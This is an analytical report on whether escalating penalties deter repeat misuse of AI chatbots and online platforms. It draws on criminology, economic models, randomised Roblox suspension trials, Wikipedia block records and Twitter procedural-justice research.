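# Graduated sanctions against repeat misusers of AI systems

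## What graduated sanctions are and how they are meant to work

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and grow heavier with each further violation or for more serious ones. Courts, regulators and sports leagues use them, as do social platforms against abusive posts and AI companies against people who misuse their chatbots. It is less clear whether escalating penalties stop AI misusers from offending again, or whether they can work at all against someone who spreads the misuse over many conversations or accounts.

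In an ordinary case, a chatbot user asks three times in a month for something the provider's rules forbid, such as text messages that pretend to come from a bank. An automated system flags each request. The provider sends a warning after the first, suspends the user for a week after the second and closes the account after the third. The user may have been running a fraud and now gives it up. Or the user may have been a fraudster who opened a new account the same evening and carried on, or someone writing staff training about fraud who should never have lost the account. The closed account produces no further violations in any of these cases, so the provider cannot tell from it which one happened.

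### From a flag to a ban

A flag is a signal from an automated system that a request or conversation may break the rules. A person or another system still has to decide whether a violation took place. A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty. Under strike expiry, a strike stops counting after a set time. The lightest penalty is a warning. A suspension removes access to the service, or to one feature or model, for a limited time, and a ban removes access with no end date. Providers can add other steps in between, such as an identity check, and can skip steps when the violation is serious.

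A session is one conversation with a model, or one run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps). One account can have thousands of sessions, and one person can have several accounts. Flags arise in sessions and bans apply to accounts, but a person decides whether to stop, so anyone studying repeat offending has to link sessions and accounts to people. *In Suspense About Suspensions* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025), which tested penalties on the gaming platform Roblox, defined a "user" as a cluster of accounts that the company's detection systems attributed to one individual, since someone with a suspended account could keep playing on another.

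Ban evasion occurs when a banned person returns to the service through another account. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one actor runs and makes look like separate users. A provider can use cross-account monitoring against both. This is an automated review that compares activity from different sessions and accounts to find misuse that no single one reveals. Displacement, in which a sanctioned user moves to another service or model instead of stopping, is harder to see because the first provider has no records of what happens there.

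### Four ways a sanction can reduce misuse

A penalty can teach a user the rule only if the user did not know it or misunderstood what it prohibited, is willing to follow it once told, and receives an explanation with the penalty. *Escalating Penalty*, guidance from the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, recommends that every penalty come with an explanation of what the user did wrong and why it is harmful. In the Institute's view, escalation works best with newcomers who do not realise that their behaviour is a problem. It works badly with motivated actors, who learn how much leniency the early steps allow and stay just within it.

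Deterrence is meant for people who know the rule and break it anyway. For it to work, they have to believe that the provider will notice the next violation, know roughly what will follow, and want to avoid it. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. One of the better studies of severity examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but were convicted of a lesser offense, which is a modest effect for such a severe penalty. A study of much harsher sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, found no effect. By contrast, street robbery rose immediately when German soldiers arrested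 the entire Danish police force in September 1944.

Severity still matters somewhat. In an experiment with people who owed court fines, the near-certain prospect of a short stay in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, and Nagin concludes from this that the consequence must be unpleasant but need not be draconian. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs says harsher sentences do little to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. A chatbot provider can address that lack of knowledge by stating the next penalty in the warning.

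Nagin also divides the certainty of punishment into the probabilities of arrest, prosecution, conviction and punishment, and points out that nearly all the evidence is about arrest. For an AI service, the equivalent steps would be a classifier flagging the misuse, a review confirming it, and a penalty reaching the right person. The analogy is loose, since most of this research is about street crime and prison. But if it holds even roughly, a provider with a severe ban policy and a detector that misses most violations has put its effort in the wrong place.

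A ban can also work by removing access, which criminologists call incapacitation. This doesn't depend on the offender learning or fearing anything, but it works only while the ban lasts and the offender has no other way to get access. It achieves little against someone who can get the same help from a competitor or from a model on their own computer.

Even a ban that users can evade may make it harder for them to continue. The evader needs a new email address and perhaps a new phone number or payment card, and loses whatever the old account had built up. The size of this setback depends on how hard the account is to replace, which the provider partly controls. The Integrity Institute describes platforms on which new users start with few tools and earn more through good conduct. A banned user who returns to such a platform has to earn those tools again. Someone who buys accounts in bulk will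 treat the price of a new one as a business expense, so the ban matters only if that expense makes each account unprofitable.

### Why the first penalty is mild

Detectors make mistakes, and a warning harms a wrongly flagged novelist or nurse far less than a ban would. Further flags may add evidence of misuse, but they add less if the detector keeps making the same mistake about the same person. A mild first step also helps the provider distinguish users who stop after a warning, whom it can keep as customers, from those who may need a heavier sanction.

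Graduated sanctions also leave the provider with a heavier penalty to threaten. If the smallest violation brings a ban, a user who has committed one has no reason to hold back from a worse one before the provider acts. Economists who study law enforcement use the term marginal deterrence for punishing graver offences more heavily than lesser ones, so that an offender has a reason to stop at the lesser. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* argues from a formal model that this can conflict with raising penalties according to an offender's record. Suppose a third petty violation brings a ban and so does a first serious one. A user with two petty strikes then risks no more by attempting something serious than by attempting something trivial.

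The best-known field evidence for starting with mild penalties comes from communities that share water, fish and timber. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed such resources for generations with others that had failed, and in 1990 she proposed eight design principles shared by the successful ones, the fifth of which was graduated sanctions. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she admits that this finding puzzled her. She had studied the police for 15 years and had learned from the economics of crime that penalties must be severe enough to make an offence not worth the risk. Yet in many of these communities, the first penalty was too small to affect whether breaking the rule was worthwhile.

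Her answer was that the first penalty works mainly as information. The offender learns that others noticed and would probably notice again, but that they still trust the offender and want only a token penalty. Everyone else learns that rule-breaking gets noticed, which matters because most of them cooperate only as long as they believe that others do. On this account, a small penalty can deter by making detection seem more certain, which fits Nagin's conclusion well.

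Only the part of Ostrom's explanation that concerns the offender's own expectations seems to apply to chatbots. She reports that her student Michael Cox coded 33 studies of her principles and that 24 supported them moderately or strongly, but that tally covers all the principles and does not isolate sanctions. Sanctions in her communities also operate alongside the other principles. Users help write the rules, watch one another or appoint people to do so, and know exactly who belongs. Chatbot users do none of this. They cannot see each other's sessions, so they do not learn when someone else is warned, and anyone with a new email address may be able to join.

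### The economists' difficulty with repeat offenders

Economists have had trouble showing why a second offence deserves a heavier penalty than the first, though most people find it obvious that it does. *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Dana, 2001) sets out the standard model, in which the expected penalty, the sanction *s* multiplied by the probability of detection *p*, should equal the harm *h*. The right sanction is therefore *s* = *h*/*p*. If a violation does $100 of harm and the authorities detect one in ten, the fine should be $1,000.

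This formula does not include the offender's record, because a factory's tenth illegal discharge does no more damage than its first. Dana adds that known offenders are easier to catch, since inspectors look at them first. If a record doubles the chance of detection to one in five, the right fine for the repeat offence falls to $500. Taken literally, the theory favours *declining* penalties for some offences, especially regulatory ones.

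*Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) reviews several explanations economists have proposed for why penalties should rise with repeat offences. First offences may be accidents. A rising scale may pick out the people most inclined to offend. The first conviction may also do so much damage to an offender's reputation that shame no longer deters them, and formal penalties have to make up for it. Miceli finds none of these entirely satisfactory on its own, and some depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, Emons (2007) models a world where even law-abiding people sometimes offend by accident, and finds that penalties should rise if the gain from the offence is large and fall if it is small. The explanation closest to chatbot misuse may be in *Repeat Offenders*, where Mungan (2009) shows that escalation can be optimal when offenders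 learn how to evade detection, since people who try to trick a model into forbidden answers do learn from failed attempts.

Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*, models the teaching function of graduated sanctions with two kinds of people over two periods. A share α do not know the rule. They break it once and, when caught, never again, however small the penalty. The rest are calculators, who break the rule whenever their gain *b* exceeds the penalty. Each offence does harm *h*, and each unit of punishment costs society *c* to impose. For simplicity, the authorities are assumed to catch every offender.

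A harsh first penalty, just large enough to cancel the gain, deters all the calculators, so only the ignorant offend, once each. The average loss per person is then α(*h* + *cb*). If a token first penalty is followed by a harsh second one, everybody offends exactly once, and the loss per person is *h*. The mild start therefore produces a smaller loss when α is greater than *h*/(*h* + *cb*).

Suppose *h* = 10, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Starting mildly is then better only if more than two thirds of potential offenders do not know the rule. If punishment is four times as costly to impose, say because each mistaken ban loses a good customer, the threshold drops to one third. If the harm rises to 100 with *c* back at 1, the threshold is about 95%. For a chatbot, the model supports a warning for a minor violation that many people commit without knowing the rule, and an immediate ban for one that could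 do grave harm and that few people commit by mistake.

Escalation works only if the enforcer can recognise a repeat offence. A calculator who opens a new free account each time always receives the first-offence penalty, so the rising scale becomes a uniformly low one. In Miceli's comparison, the uniformly low scale deters no calculators, and it costs more than the rising scale whenever any calculators exist.

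### What a reoffence rate leaves out

The usual measure of success is the reoffence rate, or recidivism, which is the share of sanctioned users whom the service catches breaking the rules again within a stated period. A serious limitation is that the rate depends on detection. The US National Academies, writing about former prisoners, call rates from official records "an imprecise and incomplete proxy" for a return to crime, because they omit undetected offences and can overcount where policing is heavier. Similarly, an AI provider's reoffence rate will rise if it starts to watch warned accounts more closely, and fall if misusers learn to phrase their requests more innocently.

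The rate also misses what a person does on a new account, unless the provider links the two accounts. Nor does it distinguish people who reformed from people who left. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, a study of Wikipedia editors, count the two groups separately for this reason. Losing an editor may hurt Wikipedia, while a chatbot provider may be glad to see a fraudster go. But the fraudster's victims gain nothing if the fraud continues with another company's model.

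A subtler problem is that offending tends to fall after a penalty even if the penalty has no effect, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Imagine a user whose requests trigger one flag a month on average, purely at random. About one month in twelve will have three or more flags. If the provider suspends the user after such a month, the expected number in the next comparable month is still one, so the suspension appears to have cut violations by at least two thirds.

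Before-and-after comparisons have misled professional evaluators. In the 1970s, evaluators of a programme for young offenders in Cook County, Illinois, reported that police contacts had dropped by 71%, from 60.5 per 100 youths a month just before the intervention to 17.7 just after release. *A Reanalysis of UDIS* (McCleary, Gordon and colleagues, 1978) found no evidence that the programme had caused the drop. Judges had picked the youths when their recent records were at their worst, and the youths had since grown older. In addition, 103 of them, more than a fifth of the sample, were counted in the "before" figure but not in the "after" one, and these were on average the most active offenders. Bans can similarly distort an AI provider's statistics by removing the worst accounts from the follow-up.

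In a later article, *Artifact in Pretest-Posttest Designs*, Maltz, Gordon and colleagues (1980) noted that several studies had found reductions of 60 to 70% whatever the intervention was, and advised against using a before-and-after drop to measure effectiveness. The remedy is to compare similar offenders who receive different penalties at the same point, ideally assigned at random. Both groups will improve for reasons unrelated to the penalty, and the penalty can explain only the difference between them.

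### How a prompt differs from a post

Nearly all the measured evidence on online sanctions comes from public or shared spaces, where other users can see an offence. Every penalty in the Roblox experiments of Gleason and colleagues began with a report from another user. Requests to a chatbot are usually private. The eventual victim does not see the conversation, and a user who got the forbidden answer is unlikely to report it, so a classifier is usually the only means of detection. The violations it misses reduce the certainty of punishment. They also make the measured reoffence rate too low, because the classifier will go on missing the same kinds of violation after a penalty.

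Privacy also weakens deterrence. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters so much partly because arrest brings disapproval from friends and family and a loss of social standing, which may be far worse than the formal penalty. Someone who loses a chatbot account may avoid these consequences by not telling anyone.

How well graduated sanctions work also depends on when the harm occurs. A cruel post does its damage as people read it, so prompt removal limits the damage. A campaign of harassment or spam takes many acts, which gives escalating penalties time to work. A model's answer, however, is complete when it arrives, and the user can keep a copy even if they are later banned. This hardly matters for a fraudster who needs fresh text every day, since losing access still interrupts the business. But a single answer may be enough for someone who wants one set of instructions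 for a weapon, so a scheme that starts with a warning would act too late. In that case the protection has to come from the model's refusal or from a filter that blocks the answer.

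## Roblox: two randomised trials of suspension length

Roblox is an online platform where people play games built by other users and talk by text and voice. About 80 million people used it each day in mid-2024. That summer the company ran two field experiments on the length of its suspensions. Gleason and colleagues, who all worked for Roblox at the time, later published them. Such trials are rare. Because Roblox assigned the longer suspensions at random, regression to the mean cannot explain a difference between the groups.

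### How the trials worked

Both trials ran for 26 days, from 19 July to 14 August 2024. The first covered 511,304 users who had just committed their first violation in a month. Half were suspended for one hour and half for one day. The second covered 262,745 users on their second violation in a month, and compared one-day suspensions with three-day ones. Roblox divided its users beforehand so that nobody could enter both trials. The researchers chose one hour as the shortest penalty because, like a timeout, it interrupts a game but lets the player come back later the same day.

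Classifiers and human moderators reviewed each user report before Roblox imposed a penalty. The violations included harassment, bullying and scams, such as asking for someone's personal information, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. The researchers excluded extremely serious violations and all users under 13. Roughly 30% of the participants were 13 to 16 years old and 40% were 17 to 24. The results therefore mostly concern everyday misconduct by teenagers and young adults.

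Roblox put all the accounts it attributed to one person in the same group and counted violations on any of them. Otherwise one person could have ended up in both groups, and someone who misbehaved on a second account would have looked reformed on the first. A longer suspension gives people more reason to switch accounts, so missing those violations would have made longer suspensions look more effective than they were. Because people could switch accounts while suspended, the researchers started counting when the suspension began rather than when it ended.

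The one-hour suspension could be even milder than it sounds, because the hour ran from the moderators' decision whether or not the user was online. A user who slept through it would only have to acknowledge a notice at the next login. For an unknown number of users, the first trial therefore compared something close to a warning with a one-day suspension.

Friends' penalties could also have affected the comparison, since a one-day suspension may seem unfair, or less serious, to someone whose friend got one hour. The researchers found no strong evidence that people suspended for a day reoffended more when more of their friends had received the one-hour penalty.

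### What the longer suspensions changed

In the first trial, 27.0% of users reoffended after a one-hour suspension and 25.2% after a one-day suspension. In the second, 47.2% reoffended after one day and 43.4% after three days. The longer suspensions reduced reoffending by 6.7% and 8.1% in relative terms, and with samples this large, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The absolute differences are 1.8 and 3.8 percentage points. In the first trial, Roblox had to extend about 55 suspensions from one hour to one day to prevent one person from reoffending. In the second, it had to extend about 26 suspensions from one day to three. Each extension added 23 hours in the first trial and 48 in the second, so both trials required a little over 50 extra days of suspension for each person kept from reoffending.

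These effects are small for such large changes in the penalty. In the first trial, making the suspension 24 times as long reduced reoffending by about a fifteenth. This fits Nagin's conclusion about severity. The trials did not vary the chance of being caught, so they cannot test his conclusion about certainty.

The longer suspensions also reduced the total number of later penalties, by 6.4% in the first trial and 3.4% in the second. In the second trial, the share of users who reoffended fell much more, by 8.1%, so the people who stopped were probably ones whom Roblox would have caught only once or twice more, while the most persistent offenders carried on. Reports from other players followed a similar pattern, falling by 4.6% in the first trial, but the change in the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

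### Offending during a suspension

For most of the first day in the first trial, one group had finished its one-hour suspension while the other was still suspended. Reoffending that day was 33% lower in the group still suspended, but it should have stopped almost entirely if nobody could get around a suspension. About two-thirds of the people who would have reoffended that day after a one-hour suspension apparently did so while suspended. In the second trial, reoffending was 26% lower while only the three-day suspension was still in force. Gleason and colleagues infer that users were probably switching to other accounts.

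This estimate covers only the likely reoffenders, who may be more inclined than others to keep a spare account, so it does not mean that two thirds of all suspended users evaded the penalty. Most suspended users would not have broken a rule that day on any account, and the figures do not show how many of them played on another account without causing trouble. The 26% in the second trial probably overstates evasion as well, because the reoffence rate includes the first day of the suspension, when both groups were suspended and the extra length could not make any difference.

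Another error works in the opposite direction, because Roblox did not link every account to its owner. According to Roblox's *Introducing the Ban API and Alt Account Detection*, which the researchers cite for their grouping of accounts, the company had tuned its detector to avoid linking unrelated accounts, even though it would then miss some alternate accounts. Anyone who moved to an unlinked account and misbehaved there counted as reformed. If longer suspensions push more people to do this, the true reductions may be even smaller than the modest ones above.

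The announcement also helps explain why switching accounts was so easy. It introduced a tool that let a game's creator ban a player, and by default the player's suspected alternate accounts, from that one game. Roblox called this a first step towards suspending altern accounts across the platform, so during the trials, a suspension from Roblox itself seems to have left a person's other accounts open.

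The data on playing time support the same conclusion. Neither trial found a significant change in total time spent on Roblox, and the number of active days fell only in the second, by 1.7%. The researchers see this as encouraging, because a platform can suspend people for longer without driving them away. But it may also mean that many people kept playing while suspended. Users in the second trial were active on about 12.4 days out of 26, or nearly every other day. Locking them out for two more days should have reduced that by about one day, but it fell by only a fifth of a day. Some may have made up for the suspension by playing on days they would otherwise have skipped, but the use of other accounts seems more likely to explain most of the difference.

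Some of the "users" may not have been single people. The standard deviation of time spent in the second trial was 8,065 hours, but 26 days contain only 624. Unless the logs were wrong, some of the groups must have contained many accounts running at once. These could have been bots, or several people whom the detector mistook for one. Suspending one account in such a group would achieve very little, and AI providers face the same problem when they suspend one account in a large network.

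### Deterrence or delay

The overall reoffence rates of 27% and 47% understate how many users reoffend, because users entered the trials throughout the 26 days and those who entered near the end had little time to reoffend. The researchers also measured reoffending by time since each user's suspension began, including at each point only users they had observed for at least that long.

| Days since suspension began | 1 hour (first trial) | 1 day (first trial) | Difference | 1 day (second trial) | 3 days (second trial) | Difference |
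|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | 1.9 points | 38.2% | 33.5% | 4.7 points |
| 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | 1.8 points | 53.9% | 50.1% | 3.8 points |
| 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | 1.2 points | 63.0% | 60.1% | 2.9 points |

After three weeks, the relative reductions in reoffending had shrunk to 3.1% and 4.6%. By then, one fewer user had reoffended for about every 83 longer suspensions in the first trial and every 34 in the second. Around three in five users on their second violation had reoffended, whichever suspension they received.

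The gap narrowed because users with the longer suspension were catching up in reoffending, although the later figures also cover fewer users, all of whom entered the trials early. Gleason and colleagues treat the remaining gap as a sign that the longer suspension was still having some effect. They may be right, but the table includes everyone who has reoffended since the suspension began, so a gap that opens during the suspension can last for weeks even if the penalty has no effect after it ends.

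By a rough calculation, delay alone could explain most of the difference between the groups in both trials. In the first trial, about 1.1% of the one-hour group reoffended for the first time on each day of the third week. If the one-day suspension had only pushed everyone's behaviour back by 23 hours, the groups would still have differed by about 1.1 percentage points on day 21. The actual difference was 1.2 points. In the second trial, a two-day delay would have left a gap of about 2.6 points, and the actual gap was 2.9.

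So delay alone could explain nearly all of the remaining effect if the suspensions had delayed everyone. But many people seem to have carried on with other accounts, so deterrence, or users having learned the rule, may explain some of the effect, though it is unclear from the trials how much. The time reoffenders took to offend again is no better as evidence that their attitudes changed. The longer suspensions increased it by about 11 hours in the first trial and 12 in the second, less than the extra time these users had spent suspended.

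### First-time and frequent violators

Many users with a first violation in a month had broken the rules before. In the first trial, only 28% had no earlier violations, while 31% had one to four and 41% had five or more. Because only the past month counted, users with long records went back to the lightest penalty, much as they would if strikes expired quickly.

The one-day suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among people with no past violations, by 9.0% among those with one to four, and by 4.4% among those with five or more. Gleason and colleagues conclude that longer suspensions work best on first-time violators. That is true of the percentages, but the absolute figures give a different impression:

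| Past violations | Reoffence rate after 1 hour | Reoffence rate after 1 day | Difference | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.6 points | −5.1% |
| One to four | 20.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 points | −3.5% |
| Five or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 1.8 points | no clear change |

Per suspension, Roblox stopped about as many frequent violators as newcomers from reoffending. The relative effect on newcomers is larger mainly because so few of them reoffend anyway. Percentages are the better guide to who responds most readily to a penalty, but percentage points are more useful to a company deciding where longer suspensions will prevent the most trouble. By that measure, the first trial gives little reason to concentrate on newcomers.

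The longer suspension reduced playing time mainly among first-time violators, who were the least likely to cause further trouble. They spent 5.1% less time on Roblox, while frequent violators played about as much as before. Perhaps the frequent violators were more attached to the platform or had more spare accounts.

The second trial gives somewhat more support to the researchers' conclusion. The three-day suspension reduced the reoffence rate from 31.5% to 27.1% among users with one to four past violations, and from 53.2% to 49.6% among those with five or more. The reduction was larger for users with shorter records in both absolute and relative terms, although the difference between 4.4 and 3.6 percentage points is not large.

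Users with many past violations were much more likely to reoffend than users with none, and the length of the suspension made little difference. After a one-hour suspension, people with five or more past violations were more than three times as likely to reoffend as people with none, a difference of almost 29 percentage points. Longer suspensions changed the reoffending rate by less than two percentage points in either group. A company could reasonably stop counting old strikes when it sets penalties and still use them to decide which users moderators should read reports about first.

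### What the trials leave open

Everyone in the trials received a suspension. In the one-hour group, 73% of users did not reoffend during the trial, but nobody knows how many of them would have stopped after a warning or without any penalty. The trials measure the effect of lengthening a suspension, which may be much smaller or larger than the effect of suspending people at all.

The researchers did not test escalation as a system either, which would require comparing a group whose penalties rise with each violation with a group whose penalties stay the same. If anything, the first trial is evidence against a very mild start, because people reoffended less after a one-day suspension than after a one-hour suspension. A very mild start might still be worthwhile if moderators often punish the wrong person, but the researchers did not measure mistaken suspensions.

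Both trials included a one-day suspension. Among the people who received it, 25.2% reoffended after a first violation in a month and 47.2% after a second. The difference doesn't show that the suspension became less effective, because people who have already offended twice in a month are more likely to offend again than those who have offended once. An AI provider would have the same problem if it compared users at different steps of its own penalty scale.

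The longest suspension lasted three days, so the results cannot be extended to a month's suspension or a permanent ban. They also provide little evidence about serious offences, which the researchers excluded for ethical reasons. A teenager who insults someone during a game may act on impulse and have little to gain by doing it again, whereas someone who uses a platform to find fraud victims still has a reason to return after a few days' suspension.

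An earlier study did include permanent suspensions, but it did not assign suspensions at random. In *Effects of suspensions on offences and damage of suspended offenders*, Yokotani and Takano (2022) analysed six months of data from Pigg Party, a Japanese chat platform where users appear as avatars. The data covered 263,491 users, 182,227 offences and 12,780 suspensions, which lasted 24 or 48 hours or were permanent. They compared what happened after the suspensions with a simulated version of the network, and found that all three lengths reduced the risk of further offences. Gleason and colleagues note that the study reported no important difference between one-day and two-day suspensions.

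Yokotani and Takano also found that the suspended users' peers offended less afterwards, an effect that the Roblox trials did not measure. Suspensions did less to restrain popular offenders, but permanent suspension was especially effective for them, so the researchers suggested that groups of popular offenders may need it. The study is weaker evidence than a trial because its comparison group was simulated, and a simulation can stand in for users who escaped suspension only if it reproduces how they would have behaved, including any regression to the mean. There was also only about one suspension for every 14 offences, although several offences may have led to a single suspension.

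Evidence from elsewhere does not settle whether suspension length matters. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found no significant difference in reoffending on Wikipedia between blocks of up to a day and longer ones, but block lengths were not randomly assigned. An effect as small as the one on Roblox would be hard to detect in such data, especially if administrators give longer blocks to worse offenders. The Roblox trials therefore deserve more weight on whether a day deters more than an hour.

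The findings have influenced Roblox's suspension policies, according to Northeastern University. Roblox still considers a user's record, and tells California's attorney general in its *2025 H2 California Terms of Service Transparency Report* that repeated violations may bring heavier penalties. For misconduct in chat, however, it has moved towards penalties that affect only the chat. Small but recurring violations used to bring a timeout of up to 30 minutes. Under the rules in Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026), published in February, timeouts range from five minutes to several days, depending on the number and severity of the violations. People who make minor mistakes get a short reminder of the rule, and repeat violators can still lose the whole account.

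A chat timeout may give users less reason to switch accounts than the suspensions in the trials did, because they can keep playing on the same account. Users who want to keep insulting people would still have a reason to switch.

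## Wikipedia: what editors do after a temporary block

Wikipedia publishes a log of every block its administrators impose, along with related discussions. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used these records to find out which first-time offenders reformed, which offended again and which left. Editors whose block an administrator shortened on appeal reoffended much less than others, even though the reduction was usually less than a day.

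### How a block works

Wikipedia editors elect administrators, who can block accounts that break the rules. A temporary block is Wikipedia's version of a suspension. The blocked editor can still read everything but can write only on their own talk page, a public page where others can leave them messages. The administrator has to post the reason for the block and its length there.

Wikipedia's blocking policy amounts to a system of graduated sanctions. Administrators should normally explain the rules and give a warning before they block an editor, and they may lengthen blocks if the problem recurs. If an account does nothing but vandalise, they can block it indefinitely without warning. Administrators choose the length of each block themselves. The median is one day, though a few blocks last far longer.

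A blocked editor can appeal on the talk page. An administrator who wasn't involved in the original decision reviews the circumstances and the editor's record, and may lift the block early.

### Which editors the study followed

The data covered 72,332 users with 104,245 temporary blocks between them. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil kept the 18,909 whose first block was for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring (editors repeatedly undoing each other's changes). They also required at least a month of activity and eight comments before the block, which left 6,026 people, or one in twelve of the original users.

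The researchers deliberately excluded vandals and spammers, because someone who opens an account in bad faith has no reason to reform. The results therefore describe people who had put some work into Wikipedia and then lost their temper or refused to back down. AI companies have users like this too, but a fraudster with spare accounts is more like the people the study excluded.

### Reform, reoffending and departure

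Within six months, 38.5% of the editors had received another block. Two-fifths of these, or 15.4% of all the editors, were blocked again within a week. 30% of the editors made their last comment on Wikipedia's talk pages within six months of the block, and a third of these did so during the block itself.

These groups overlap, since an editor could receive a second block in March and leave in May. The researchers counted the 47.7% of editors who never received another block as reformed. That figure is an upper limit because it includes editors who left and editors whose later offences went unpunished. The study followed accounts, so an editor who came back under a new name would look like one who had left.

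The paper's introduction gives a much lower reoffence rate, 18% of "established members" within six months. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil do not explain this figure or define established members, and the departure rates they give for this group are identical to those for all 6,026 editors. The 18% may be a mistake or a leftover from an earlier analysis. It is unlikely to be the share who reoffended and stayed, because then practically everyone who left after their block ended would have had to reoffend first. The 38.5% is the better figure to use because it has a clear definition and a stated sample.

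To find out who leaves and who reoffends, the researchers paired editors who were similar in some important respect but ended up differently. They matched each editor who left during a first block with one whose first block fell at about the same date and who stayed for at least six more months. Matching reoffenders was harder, because people who write more have more chances to break a rule. The researchers counted everything a reoffender did on the talk pages between their first and second blocks, and paired them with someone who did at least as much after their only block. This gave them 1,156 editors in matched pairs for departure and 3,278 for reoffending within six months.

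The busiest editors were less likely to leave during a block and more likely to reoffend afterwards. Reoffenders also received their comments from a smaller group of people, which suggests long arguments with the same few opponents. But these patterns were weak. A model based on editors' activity and time on Wikipedia identified the reoffender 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model based only on the length of the block did no better than guessing.

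### Longer blocks and the Roblox result

Among editors blocked for more than a day, 30% left within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. The two groups did not differ significantly in reoffending, which seems to conflict with the Roblox trials.

Under the policy, administrators setting the length of a block should consider how serious the behaviour was, whether the editor has done it before and how likely they are to repeat it. Editors with long blocks therefore probably had a higher risk of reoffending to begin with, so equal reoffence rates could mean that the longer blocks reduced reoffending.

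The study was also too small to detect an effect like the one on Roblox. It excluded editors whose blocks had changed in length, and since administrators shortened about 15% of blocks, this left roughly 5,100 people. Even with an even split into two groups, only a difference in reoffending of about 2.7 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant. At Wikipedia's reoffence rate, the reductions that Gleason and colleagues found after three weeks would be less than two points, and the effect might have been even smaller after six months.

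The two studies also compared sanctions of different lengths. The Wikipedia study's "short" group contained every block of up to a day, so it included both lengths in the first Roblox comparison, an hour and a day. The people sanctioned were different too, because an editor with a grievance about an article can easily wait a day, while a short suspension interrupts a teenager's game.

The Wikipedia data are consistent with the Roblox result, but they also suggest that longer penalties may drive away people the community would like to keep, an effect that was barely visible on Roblox. The gap in departures remained after the researchers accounted for editors' activity and time on the site. Still, editors with long blocks had probably behaved worse and may already have been closer to leaving. Some may also have switched accounts instead of leaving.

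### Apologies, complaints and shortened blocks

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil could not ask editors whether they thought their block was fair, so they looked for clues in what the editors wrote to administrators while blocked. They used software to pick out apologies and challenging questions, such as demands to know which policy the editor had broken, and drew up a list of words like "unjust", "wrongly" and "unfounded".

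In the matched sample, about 45% of the editors had reoffended. The share was lower among those who apologised and higher among those who asked challenging questions. It was also higher among those who called the block unfair, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers compared editors of similar age and activity on the site.

The result was stronger for editors whose blocks were shortened on appeal. They were significantly more likely to reform, although the median reduction was only 22 hours. Block length itself seemed to make no difference, so the researchers think the successful appeal may have. They suggest that an editor who gets a hearing and some mercy comes to see the system as fair and is then more willing to follow its rules.

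Lifting a block early may make an editor less likely to reoffend, but administrators are supposed to release the editors who are least likely to reoffend anyway. Under the policy, they can lift a block early if the editor agrees to stop and seems to have learned from the matter, and can refuse if the editor has misbehaved again after an earlier release. If administrators judge this well, editors released early will reoffend less often than the others even if early release has no effect on anyone.

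The researchers think it unlikely that the released editors had done nothing wrong, because Wikipedia's guidance on appeals describes mistaken blocks as extremely rare. However, the blocking policy lists clear mistakes among the common reasons for unblocking. The researchers also point out that people who apologise are usually admitting guilt, yet reoffend less. This is a reasonable argument against the released editors being innocent, but it doesn't rule out that they were sorry. Editors who apologised were significantly more likely to win early release, as one would expect if administrators were selecting for remorse. Matching on age and activity cannot remove this problem, because two equally active editors can differ greatly in how much they regret what they did.

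By 2024, the policy also let administrators release an editor early if the editor agreed to keep away from a particular page, topic or person, in some cases for up to a year. If administrators did this during the study period, some editors may have stayed out of trouble because they were barred from the dispute that had led to their block.

A randomised trial on Reddit shows how strongly an appeals process can sort people. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) studied a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. For four months, half of the banned users who appealed followed the normal procedure, while the others first had to answer questions about their behaviour and the community's rules. About 70% of the second group gave up, including 91% of those whose appeals contained toxic language. Moderators still granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups,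 so those who gave up were mostly people whose appeals would have been refused. The trial did not measure reoffending, but it makes it more plausible that successful appellants were different from the start.

A better test would randomly shorten blocks for editors whose appeals are borderline. If that isn't possible, researchers might be able to use Wikipedia's public records to compare similar appeals that happened to be decided by lenient or strict administrators.

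### Does fair treatment reduce reoffending?

The idea behind the Wikipedia result comes from research on procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority makes and communicates its decisions. In studies of courts and police, people obey more willingly if they had a chance to give their side and the authority seemed neutral, respectful and well-intentioned. They can accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair.

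In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) asked 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on abuse, hateful conduct or self-harm how fairly Twitter had treated them, then checked its records for the next 90 days. About 22% broke a rule again. People who felt fairly treated did so less often. Whether they agreed with Twitter's decision mattered only to the extent that it affected how fair the process seemed.

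But the relationship was very weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, it was between −0.05 and −0.07, and the statistical model explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending. Past violations predicted reoffending better than feelings about fairness did. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, and people who feel well treated by a platform may be more cooperative anyway. Katsaros and colleagues accept that their survey cannot establish cause.

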